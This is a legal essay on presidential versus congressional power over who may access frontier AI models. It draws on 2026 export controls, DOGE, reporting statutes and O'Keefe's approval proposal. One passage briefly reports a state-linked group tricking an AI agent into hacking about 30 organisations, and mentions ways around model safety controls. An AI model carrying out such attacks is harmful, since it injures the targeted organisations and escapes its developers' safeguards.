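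Even if the broad reading is right, it would stop Congress from overruling the President about whom to trust, and a request for the names of the people he has trusted does not overrule him. To withhold the names, the President's lawyers would also have to argue that the list is itself national security information and that he controls who sees it. That may be true of the names of undercover intelligence officers, but it is less obviously true of the names of two civil servants who test an AI company's models.

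### How a statute changes the President's position

Blackmun's opinion concerns a case in which no statute opposed the President. When a statute does, courts usually turn to an older case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman had his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, seize most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from cutting off supplies to the army. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more than the majority's.

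Jackson argued that a President's powers expand or shrink depending on what Congress has done, and he sorted the possibilities into three categories. A President might, for example, let two political advisers use an unrestricted AI model held by a federal agency.

| What Congress has done | The President's position, according to Jackson | The two advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a statute letting the President choose the users | At its strongest, because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate | A challenger would almost certainly lose |
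| Passed nothing on the subject | In a "zone of twilight", where he relies on his own powers and Congress may share them | The outcome would depend on the circumstances |
| Passed a statute limiting use to trained testers | At its "lowest ebb", because he has only his own powers minus any that Congress has over the subject | He would have to show that Congress had no power to set the limit |

Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had already provided other ways for the government to obtain what it needed from industry. His lawyers argued that American soldiers fighting in Korea needed the steel. Jackson replied that the Constitution makes the President commander of the army and navy, not of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants". Congress raises, funds and makes rules for the forces. Jackson would have given a President the widest latitude to use those forces against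 the outside world, but much less to use the same power against a domestic industry.

AI companies are a domestic industry too. A general who chooses which officers may use an AI system in a battle is exercising the kind of command Jackson wanted to protect. An official who tells a company in San Francisco which customers it may serve is acting much more like Sawyer when he took over the mills, even if the official is worried about a foreign enemy.

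Presidents sometimes win even when they defy a statute, the weakest position in Jackson's categories. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court applied those categories and allowed the executive to disregard a statute about how passports describe people born in Jerusalem. The Court held that only the President can recognise foreign governments, and that Congress was trying to make him contradict his own position on recognition. A President who wanted to ignore a statute on AI access would need to show that he had similarly exclusive power over that access. Congress's powers over commerce, government spending and the armed forces would make that hard.

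In a dispute over secrecy agreements, the Supreme Court had a chance to decide whether Congress may restrict the President's control of classified information, but did not. Officials with clearances had to sign agreements not to disclose secrets. Congress worried that the wording would discourage them from reporting wrongdoing, including to Congress, and in 1987 it barred agencies from spending money to enforce some versions of the agreements. The American Foreign Service Association, which represents diplomats, sued Steven Garfinkel, who ran the office that oversees classification, and other officials to make the government comply. A federal judge ruled in 1988 that Congress had unconstitutionally interfered with the President.

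The government defended that ruling before the Supreme Court. Its brief, the Department of Justice's *American Foreign Service Association, et al., Appellants v. Steven Garfinkel, et al* (1988), rests on the claim that the Constitution gives the President "the primary responsibility and power" to protect national security information within the executive branch. In *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989), the justices threw out the judge's constitutional ruling without deciding whether it was correct. They told him to return to the question only if he could not resolve the case another way.

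The Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress has the power to pass a statute on access records. Under Justice Jackson's approach in Youngstown, a President who refused to obey such a statute would start from the weaker position.

### The administration's decisions in the summer of 2026

Even if the President had sole control of access to secrets, the argument would still need its third premise, that this control extends to frontier AI. One way to test that premise is to ask what authority the administration relied on when it started influencing who could use particular models. The dates in the table come from two critical accounts, the August letter from five senators published by Senator Schiff's office and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

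| Date | Decision | Authority used | Had Congress delegated it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump tells agencies to design a scheme for early government access to powerful models | His general power to direct agencies | No, but he needed no delegation because companies can decline |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | It had delegated power over exports, but lawyers dispute whether using a model counts as an export |
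| 26 June | Commerce lets a defined group of partners use Mythos 5 again | The same Act | As for 12 June |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits its new model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners | A request from the government, with no statute named | No |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | The same Act | Yes |
| 8 July | The administration approves a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios | No statute named | No |

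Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the Director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Director would use a classified process that measures how good a model is at hacking. A developer could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to pick those partners. The order calls for protection against insider risk while the government has access, but it does not require agencies to list the officials who get that access or to report anything to Congress.

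Trump cited only the general authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States," as presidents usually do in such orders. He was instructing his subordinates and inviting companies to cooperate, so the order does not show whether he had the power to compel companies to cooperate.

### Whether using a model is an export

Ten days later, Commerce did use compulsion, issuing a directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person. The law firm called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

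Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. This letter was new in its breadth, applying to every foreign national in the world, even though Commerce had not previously controlled access to either model.

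Truman relied on the President's inherent powers, but Lutnick instead cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. Neither obviously justifies restricting, for example, a Canadian engineer in California.

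The word "export" was also a problem. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But Commerce has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Fable 5's users never see its weights. Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay argues against this because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

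Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. A week later, Commerce told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That made it less likely that a judge would decide whether Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

Commerce has a stronger legal case for regulating people who handle the weights directly, since the *Harvard Law Review* essay concedes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. In the invented laboratory, 20 people can copy the weights. If three of them were foreign nationals without permanent residence, Commerce could probably require a licence for those three. Its claim over a customer in Toronto is much more doubtful. The power Congress delegated therefore covers some of the people on an access record more clearly than it covers the public, though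 Commerce mostly used it against the public.

Congress made this power hard to challenge in court. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute that lets people sue agencies for acting unreasonably, although a company can still argue that an official broke the Constitution or went beyond the Act. Other agencies provided little check either. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the restrictions had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Executive Order 14409 had involved the Treasury, the NSA and several other bodies in judging which models were dangerous, but one department acted without that process ten days after Trump signed the order.

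### The security reasons

In the order, Trump gave as reasons for government involvement in advanced AI that the technology makes the country stronger and that it raises new security problems agencies need to deal with together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI as the aims. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

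Lutnick's letter was more specific. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic said instead that the government was concerned about reported ways of getting around the models' safety controls, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Both accounts could be true, since a foreign spy would want a way around those controls. But if the weaknesses were common, Lutnick's reason would have applied to other companies too. He also did not explain in the letter which military uses the two models made possible.

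Evidence supports the general fear. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked one of the company's AI agents into attacking about 30 organisations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic later reported that an early version of its most advanced model had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. An official who learned this would find it hard to justify doing nothing about foreign access.

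This supports the third premise only in part. It shows that frontier AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands, but Blackmun was writing about secrets, which the government holds and which lose their value once the wrong person learns them. Anthropic owned Fable 5 and was selling the public access to it when Lutnick intervened. Many things are dangerous without being secret, including anthrax and fighter jets, and Congress has passed detailed laws about who may have them. No one thinks those laws intrude on the President's powers merely because they concern national security. If frontier AI is sensitive because it is dangerous, it belongs with the things Congress already regulates. Whether the government could also treat a model as a secret by classifying it is a separate question.

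### The dispute over de facto licensing

By late June, members of Congress and legal commentators were questioning how far the administration's power went. The Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Lutnick calling the directive a significant new application of export control law. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried about the government's new readiness to intervene.

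Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the fullest case against the administration in August. He argues that the separate steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the company may release it. The scheme in the June order is formally voluntary, but companies had just seen Commerce force a competitor to withdraw its two best models. Conner also notes that the administration reportedly finished the scheme's details in early August but did not publish them.

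His best evidence is that on 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. Conner infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI presented the change as part of its continuing contact with the government, and Conner cites no explicit threat. A company might also agree to a short delay because it shares the government's worry about hacking or wants officials to think well of it.

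The administration's answer is Section 3(c) of the order, which states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new AI models. Conner calls the June directive a "stark contradiction" of this. He has a point politically, but the two are legally compatible because the clause only prevents officials from using that section as authority for a licence. Lutnick used a statute instead, and a President cannot repeal a statute by executive order. Section 3(c) therefore offers companies very little protection.

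A defender of the administration could add that the restrictions lasted only 18 days and that publishing a model's weakness before the company has fixed it would help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep the technical details secret for a while, but it does not explain why the names of the officials who decided, or of the partners who kept their access, should stay secret after the fix.

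In Conner's most worrying example, officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, without anyone outside knowing. There is no sign that this happened. But OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were in its preview, so officials already had a list of outsiders with early access to a frontier model. They got it without a statute or a subpoena, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention giving Congress the list.

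Conner accepts that the executive may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the President temporary legal power to impose such restrictions if the administration discloses its decisions and courts can review them, perhaps with a way for Congress to overrule them. In Jackson's terms, the President would give up the freedom of the twilight zone for the much stronger position of acting with Congress's approval. A President who expected to win every fight with AI companies might not want that exchange.

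### Where the President's claim is strongest

When the administration compelled a company to restrict access, it relied on power that Congress had delegated. That undermines the executive's conclusion as it applies to decisions about companies, because Congress can amend, repeal or attach conditions to a delegation. When the senators who wrote in August asked the administration to explain its policy, they likewise said that officials who use power delegated by Congress must keep Congress informed.

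The export control statute already has such a condition. Commerce must give the committees responsible for export controls information it obtains under the statute, including licence applications, if the chair or the most senior minority member asks. If Anthropic had applied for a licence for its foreign engineers and named them in the application, the most senior Democrat on one of those committees could have asked to see it, despite being in the minority. The provision does not clearly cover Commerce's deliberations, so the committees might not learn which officials had pressed for the directive.

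The third premise is most convincing for access inside the government. Blackmun wrote specifically about people in executive branch jobs, and a President who decides which NSA analysts may test an unreleased model is doing something very like granting a clearance. The same is true for the two government testers on the invented laboratory's record and for any White House adviser who gets a login from an agency. The President does not need a statute to make these decisions, but he would still be relying on Congress's silence. If Congress required agencies by law to record those people, he could refuse only by claiming exclusive authority over the subject, which *Egan* does not establish and *Garfinkel* left open.

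## Requiring the executive branch to say who has access

Statutes already require presidents to report to Congress on spying, secret weapons programmes and their own staff. Most of these statutes require information about operations and money, but little about individuals. A law on officials' privileged access to frontier AI could work in much the same way, but Congress would have to state explicitly that the reports must cover people as well as programmes.

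### Ways to get information by statute

The simplest requirement is a recurring report, in which a department head sends a committee the same kinds of information every year so members can compare years. But a political adviser who had a login to an unrestricted model from March to May would not appear on a list of everyone who had access on 31 December. Congress can learn of such cases by requiring notice within a few days of an event, such as an agency giving access to someone outside its testing team.

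A committee can't tell whether a report is true just by reading it. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, can read nearly all of an agency's records, so they could compare its record of who has access with the permissions set on its computers. They report to Congress twice a year. However, Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them.

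In 2001 the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress instead of the President, asked Vice President Dick Cheney who had met with the task force drafting the administration's energy policy. Cheney refused to say, and the Office sued. Judge John Bates dismissed the case in 2002 because the head of the Office had not suffered the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue, and the Office did not appeal. Congress passed a law in 2017 confirming that the Office may sue for records, but Bates based his ruling on the Constitution, so a court might still dismiss a similar suit.

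Congress can also withhold money without going to a judge. In the defence policy act of December 2025, it held back a quarter of the travel budget of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until he gave committees unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. It could similarly hold back part of an agency's AI budget until the agency filed an access record. But that budget may pay for testing whether models are dangerous, so Congress would do better to withhold money whose loss would affect officials more than the public.

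### What existing laws reveal about individuals

The President must keep the intelligence committees of both chambers "fully and currently informed" of American intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The rules are stricter for covert actions, operations to influence events abroad without revealing the American role. The President must approve each one in a written finding, which must list every agency that will take a significant part and state whether outsiders will too, but does not have to name any officers.

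This duty would cover an NSA operation that used a frontier model to spy on a foreign government, and the committees could ask who ran it. It is much less clear that the duty covers the NSA's tests of a company's unreleased model, and it almost certainly doesn't cover a White House adviser who uses that model to plan a speech.

In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress. They are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the most senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. This arrangement suits an access record in that it keeps the number of readers small while including four members of the opposition. But the eight can do little with what they learn. The George W. Bush administration told only them about the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme and forbade them to tell other members. In January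 2006 the Congressional Research Service noted that the statute allows this limit only for covert actions. If the programme was ordinary intelligence collection, the restriction seemed inconsistent with the law.

Congress tightened the rules in 2010. A President who limits notice must now give written reasons, reconsider within 180 days, and tell the other committee members that he has withheld something from them. He must also record which members he has told and when. The law therefore already requires a dated list of people with access to a secret, though the list covers only legislators.

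The law on special access programmes, 10 U.S.C. 119, covers military projects with tighter controls than ordinary classified work. Each year the Secretary of Defense reports their budgets, costs and main milestones to the defence committees, and a new programme can't start until 30 days after the committees receive notice of it. If the Secretary thinks including certain information would harm national security, he can give it only to the chair and most senior minority member of each committee. The Pentagon keeps a list of who has access to each programme, but the statute does not require it to send those lists to Congress.

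| Law | What Congress learns | What it learns about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform the intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, including significant planned ones | Nothing automatically, but the committees can ask |
| Rules on covert action | The President's approval of each operation | Which agencies take part and whether outsiders do |
| 10 U.S.C. 119 | Budgets, milestones and new special access programmes | Nothing automatically |
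| Reporting on security clearances, 2010 | Annual totals | How many employees and contractors hold each level of clearance |
| Reporting on White House staff, 1994 | An annual staff list | Names, titles and pay |

The White House staff list is the best precedent. Every July the President sends Congress the name of everyone who works in the White House Office, including people on loan from other agencies. He may leave out someone's details to protect national defence or foreign policy, but he has to say how many people this affects, and the committees that receive the list can ask to inspect what is missing. Presidents of both parties have filed it since 1995. The list doesn't show which staff have a login to an unrestricted AI model, but Congress could require a column for that.

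### The dispute over classified disclosures to Congress

A President could object that some of this information is classified and that he alone decides whether Congress sees it. The Justice Department developed that position in two opinions in the 1990s. In 1995 Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, told a congressman about a CIA informant's connection to killings in Guatemala. In November 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on the law, concluded that Congress could not give lower-ranking employees a right to pass on classified information without authorisation, because that would take control of the information away from the President.

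In May 1998 Randolph Moss, a lawyer from the same office, told the House Intelligence Committee that a whistleblower bill was unconstitutional for this reason, relying partly on *Egan*. The Senate had already passed the bill by 93 votes to one. Congress settled for a weaker law, under which intelligence employees normally take their complaint to an inspector general, who passes it to the head of the agency, who forwards it to the committees. President Bill Clinton signed it but said that it did not limit his authority to control the disclosure of classified information to Congress.

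Both opinions concern an employee who bypasses a superior. A law on access records would put the duty on the head of an agency, who answers to the President, so no one would be bypassed. But Moss's reasoning extends beyond the whistleblower bill. If the President must always be free to decide whether a particular disclosure is safe, Congress can't decide in advance that a list of names must be disclosed either.

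Presidents have made that broader claim in signing statements, which explain how they interpret the bills they sign. In 2006, Bush signed a renewal of the Patriot Act that required additional reports to Congress on the FBI's surveillance powers. He said he would interpret those provisions as allowing him to withhold information that could "impair foreign relations, national security, the deliberative processes of the Executive". Trump similarly objected when he signed a pandemic relief law in 2020 that had an inspector general report to Congress without presidential supervision.

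Officials may follow a signing statement even though it doesn't repeal the law, and a committee that receives an incomplete report may not notice the omission. Congress could reduce this risk by copying the rule for the White House staff list, which requires the President to report how many people he leaves out.

Fisher and others who defend Congress reply that it can't use its own powers over the armed forces sensibly without information. They add that secrecy is meant to keep information from enemies, and Congress is not one. The executive's best answer is that the Speech or Debate Clause would prevent prosecutors from charging a senator who read the list aloud in the chamber. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read out parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. This risk is a reason to show the list to only a few members, but not to withhold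 it from Congress entirely.

Judges have tried to avoid ruling outright for Congress or the executive. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the FBI's requests for warrantless wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop the phone company from complying. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to accept that either branch always had final authority and told them to negotiate. When they failed to agree, the court worked out a compromise in 1977. Committee staff would see a sample of the requests after the executive had removed details that identified the targets, and a judge would settle disputes about whether the editing was accurate.

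The case also shows that the Justice Department, unlike an AI company, might be able to sue to block a congressional subpoena for a record that includes government testers.

Executive privilege would probably protect little of an access record. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) so that Presidents could get candid advice, but ruled that other needs could outweigh it. A note that an adviser received a login on 3 March contains no advice. The privilege might cover the adviser's questions to the model if they were part of preparing a recommendation for the President.

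### Reporting and vetoes after Chadha

Congress might want to block someone's access as well as learn about it, but the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) prevents it from letting a committee cancel an official's login.

Jagdish Rai Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa ran out. Immigration law then let the Attorney General suspend a deportation that would cause extreme hardship, but either chamber of Congress could overrule him. The House overruled him in December 1975 in the cases of Chadha and five others. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, and that Congress can do that only by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the President.

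If one chamber can't do this, a single committee can't either. A committee that used a statutory power to withdraw a government tester's login would be overriding an executive decision about one person, as the House did with Chadha. In practice, officials sometimes drop a plan because a committee that controls their budget objects to it, but they could lawfully ignore the objection.

A duty to report differs from a legislative veto because the official who receives access keeps it, whatever Congress thinks of the report. *Chadha* is good evidence for this distinction. The immigration law in that case also required the Attorney General to send Congress a detailed statement of the facts and his reasons each time he suspended a deportation. The Court struck down the veto but left that requirement in place, so Congress could still receive information about named individuals.

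Congress can also require an agency to report and then wait, as it does for special access programmes. It might require 30 days' notice before anyone outside a testing team could use an unrestricted model. Congress could pass a law against the access in that time, but few bills pass in 30 days, so the main benefit would be that the agency had to justify the access to Congress before it began. An agency facing a cyberattack could not wait that long, so the law would need an exception for emergencies.

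### What Congress learned about DOGE

In 2025 members of Congress asked the executive branch for information much like what an access record would contain. On 20 January, President Trump ordered agencies to give the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. Within two weeks DOGE staff were inside the Treasury office that makes most federal payments. *Wired* named six of DOGE's young engineers on 2 February, before anyone had given Congress a list of names.

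Three days later Senator Mark Warner and other members of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. They complained that nobody had told Congress who worked for DOGE or how it vetted its staff before they saw classified material and personal data. The same day, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee moved to subpoena Musk, but Republicans blocked them by one vote.

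In a letter to Congress on 4 February, the Treasury named one person, Tom Krause, and said that the staff working with him would have "read-only" access to payment data, meaning they could view it but not change it.

Courts obtained much more information. On 6 February, in a case brought by unions and a retirees' group, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly named Krause and Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer, as the only people from DOGE allowed access. The following week a Treasury official told a court in New York under oath that on 5 February, the day after the letter to Congress, Elez had mistakenly been given permission to change data in one payment system. The official said Treasury staff had discovered the error the next morning and had found no sign that Elez had used the permission. Elez had already resigned over racist social media posts. The judge in New York later ordered the Treasury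 to report how it had vetted and trained the DOGE team and whom its members answered to.

In a case about the Social Security Administration, the government described each DOGE team member's job and access but replaced the names with numbers, saying the staff might face harassment. The judge could still tell what each person was able to see. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the court that some of its earlier statements about what the team had done with the data were wrong, so even a sworn account of access needs checking.

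In June 2025, the Supreme Court let DOGE use Social Security records while a lawsuit over that access continued. In a separate lawsuit, it told lower courts to narrow a demand for information about DOGE's internal recommendations.

Lawsuits over DOGE gave private citizens and state governments names, dates and permissions that members of Congress did not get. The plaintiffs could sue because the systems DOGE accessed held people's bank details and social security numbers, which federal privacy law protects. A model's weights are not a record about any particular person, so if a White House adviser had secret access to an unrestricted model, it is hard to think of anyone who could show a court that this had harmed them. Lawsuits like those that revealed the most about DOGE would mostly be unavailable, which makes a disclosure statute more important for AI than it was for the Treasury's payment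 systems.

### The letters of 2026

Without such a statute, members who wanted to know about officials' control over AI in 2026 had to write letters. Five Democratic senators sent the best-known letter on 3 August to six senior officials, including Wiles, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the group, sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Warner, who had asked about DOGE, also signed.

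The text from the Office of Senator Schiff contains nine questions. In the third, the senators ask for "the agencies and officials responsible" for judging how risky a model is and for deciding whether companies may develop, release or export it. They also ask who is responsible for decisions about access by customers and foreign nationals. They list the bodies whose roles they want explained, including the NSA, the National Security Council and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department.

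The request concerns control over access. It would cover an official who decided that Anthropic's customers could not use Mythos 5, but not an analyst who spent June trying out the model at the NSA, unless the analyst also helped judge its risks. The administration could satisfy the wording with a job title, such as "the Under Secretary," without revealing whether a White House aide had told that official what to decide.

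The senators came closer to requesting a record in two other questions. They asked how officials document the changes they tell a company to make to a model, and in what capacity outside experts can take part in testing. The senators gave the administration 30 days to respond and said it could put sensitive material in a classified annex, so they were not insisting that the public see the names.

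No reply seems to have become public. The administration also kept its framework for testing models secret. MeriTalk noted that it had not said what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that this had not changed. The same month, a group of organisations asked for the framework's release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that it gives the government the first look at powerful models and the power to keep them from the public. They also worried that if only the largest companies saw the framework, those companies would gain an advantage over smaller ones. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed who has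 access to the framework as an unanswered question.

Two different senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, followed up in October. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, presented this as part of a sustained push for answers. According to 李, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, they wanted to know whether technology companies had lobbied the administration into weakening its plans. They cited press reports that a May draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, then 75 days of testing with a limited set of users, and would have let officials block a dangerous model. After executives objected, the scheme became voluntary. The reports also said that Mark Zuckerberg and Musk later complained to Trump, and that the testing period then fell from 90 days to 30.

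The two senators asked for records of meetings and messages between companies and officials, earlier drafts of the order, and a 31-item questionnaire that the administration had reportedly sent to the industry. They set a deadline of 19 October. A full answer would identify many of the people in companies and government who shaped the rules on early access, but not who got to use the models. No answer to this letter seems to have become public by December either.

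Later that month Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked about access to the President's own conversations with AI. They had read reports that Trump spent hours using Grok with Musk in December 2025. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* lists "data access controls" and contracts with AI companies among the subjects they wanted covered in a private White House briefing by 11 November. They also asked whether third parties could see the conversations, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). An engineer at xAI, for example, might be able to read what the President asked, whereas the usual worry is about officials' access to a company's model. The White House told Politico only that it keeps every record the law requires.

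The administration has at least said publicly who coordinates its AI policy. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that it will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton chairs it, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) identifies Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as a vice chair. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) describes a November letter to Clayton from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, who asked for better cyberdefences rather than the names of people with access. The administration's announcements don't show whether Clayton can decide who may use a model,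 or whether he has access to one himself.

### O'Keefe's proposal for congressional approval

Congress could also refuse to let agencies use certain AI systems until it knows who will operate them. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes this for the government work most open to abuse. The work he suggests covering includes criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country.

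Like Forethought, O'Keefe worries that AI systems would obey orders that soldiers and civil servants might refuse. The Senate confirms the person who runs a department, so he thinks Congress should have a similar say over a system that could do nearly all of the department's work.

Under his plan, Congress would ban AI from these areas by default. To use a system, the President would submit a proposal describing the technology, its safeguards, its permitted and forbidden uses and its "authorized users". Congress could negotiate changes and would then vote on an ordinary bill to allow the system. Officials who wilfully used a system without approval, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress could make an approval expire after a set time, or make it void if the agency broke the conditions.

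O'Keefe's plan avoids the problem in *Chadha* because the approval would be a law, passed by both chambers and signed by the President. The plan also gives the executive a reason to disclose its users, since the executive can't use the system otherwise. But "authorized users" could mean a category, such as trained prosecutors in one division, and O'Keefe does not say the President would have to name individuals. Congress would need to ask for a current list of names as a condition of approval.

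The plan also leaves a gap where an access record would be most useful. O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without approval, because they could not otherwise prepare a proposal. He admits that Congress would have to define testing carefully to prevent abuse. Even with a good definition, the exemption would cover most of the officials who test companies' unreleased models under Trump's June order, as well as the two government testers in the invented laboratory. A White House adviser who used an unrestricted model for political strategy would not need approval either, since that isn't one of the protected areas.

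O'Keefe thinks the most compelling objection is that Congress is too gridlocked and partisan to judge complicated technology, and might stop the government from using AI well. He replies that letting the executive automate itself without much more oversight would be disastrous, and that detailed control has precedents. Early Congresses decided how many soldiers the army had and what they ate each day, and Congress is still closely involved in weapons purchases. These precedents show that Congress has the authority, but not that it would act in time. Under a default ban, a deadlocked Congress would leave police and prosecutors without useful systems, and the President would blame Congress for unsolved crimes.

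To give Congress more expertise, O'Keefe would create a Congressional AI Research Office with permanent technical staff, some working for the majority, some for the minority and some for both. Staff with security clearances could examine classified systems on secure computers. He does not want Congress to depend on the executive's own testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The office could also read access records, like the evaluator that the Foundation for American Innovation proposes. O'Keefe concedes that these resources alone are unlikely to get Congress to act.

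A simple reporting duty would require much less of Congress than approving each system, because the reports would keep arriving even if Congress became gridlocked after passing the law. But the law would be hard to pass, because Trump could veto it and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas should go into AI legislation in 2027. The leading ideas, such as safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, mostly concern companies. Democrats could add a reporting duty for agencies to the annual defence bill or a spending bill, which a President is more reluctant to veto.

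## How far the comparison with classified information holds

Both sides of the argument about frontier AI appeal to the government's decades of experience controlling who sees its secrets. People who think the President should decide who gets access, and how much Congress hears about it, say he already does this for classified information. People who want access records reply that the classification system vets millions of employees, keeps lists of who can see what, and still lets some members of Congress examine it.

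The President's side is right only if frontier AI legally resembles a government secret. The other side's argument depends much less on that resemblance, because a method designed for one purpose can work well for another, as when surgeons adopted checklists from pilots.

Most of the rules on classified information come from Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The text is on the White House's *21st Century Government* page.

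### Who made the model

Under the order, an official can classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for", or under the control of, the US government. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, such as military plans or scientific matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The weights of a model that can break into computer systems would probably meet the last two conditions, but most frontier models fail the first because private companies made them and keep the weights on computers they own or rent.

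Restricting who can use a model, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, is too broad a test of government control. Commerce also restricts exports of machine tools and chip designs, and that doesn't make the designs government secrets. But the order does not define control, so a government lawyer might still argue that the restriction put the models under the government's control.

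Officials' findings about a private model are different, because the government produces them itself. Trump's June order, for instance, classifies the process for measuring models' hacking abilities, so an engineer who built a model and holds its weights could still need a clearance to read how the NSA scored it.

So the comparison does little to show that the President controls access inside a company. Ownership of the weights matters little to supporters of access records, because the government already vets staff at private laboratories under the select agent programme.

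### Knowledge and ability

In the order, "access" means "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". Someone who reads a war plan has had access to it, even if they never act on what they read. Privileged access to an AI model is mostly an ability to do things. If the government owned a frontier model and had classified its weights, only some of the six powers would clearly count as access under the order.

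| Power over the model | Would it count as access to the secret? |
|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Yes |
| Change the weights or training data | Usually, but someone could alter the data without ever opening the weights |
| Use the model without restrictions | Doubtful, because the user sees answers and not weights |
| Change the standing instructions | No, unless the instructions are secret too |
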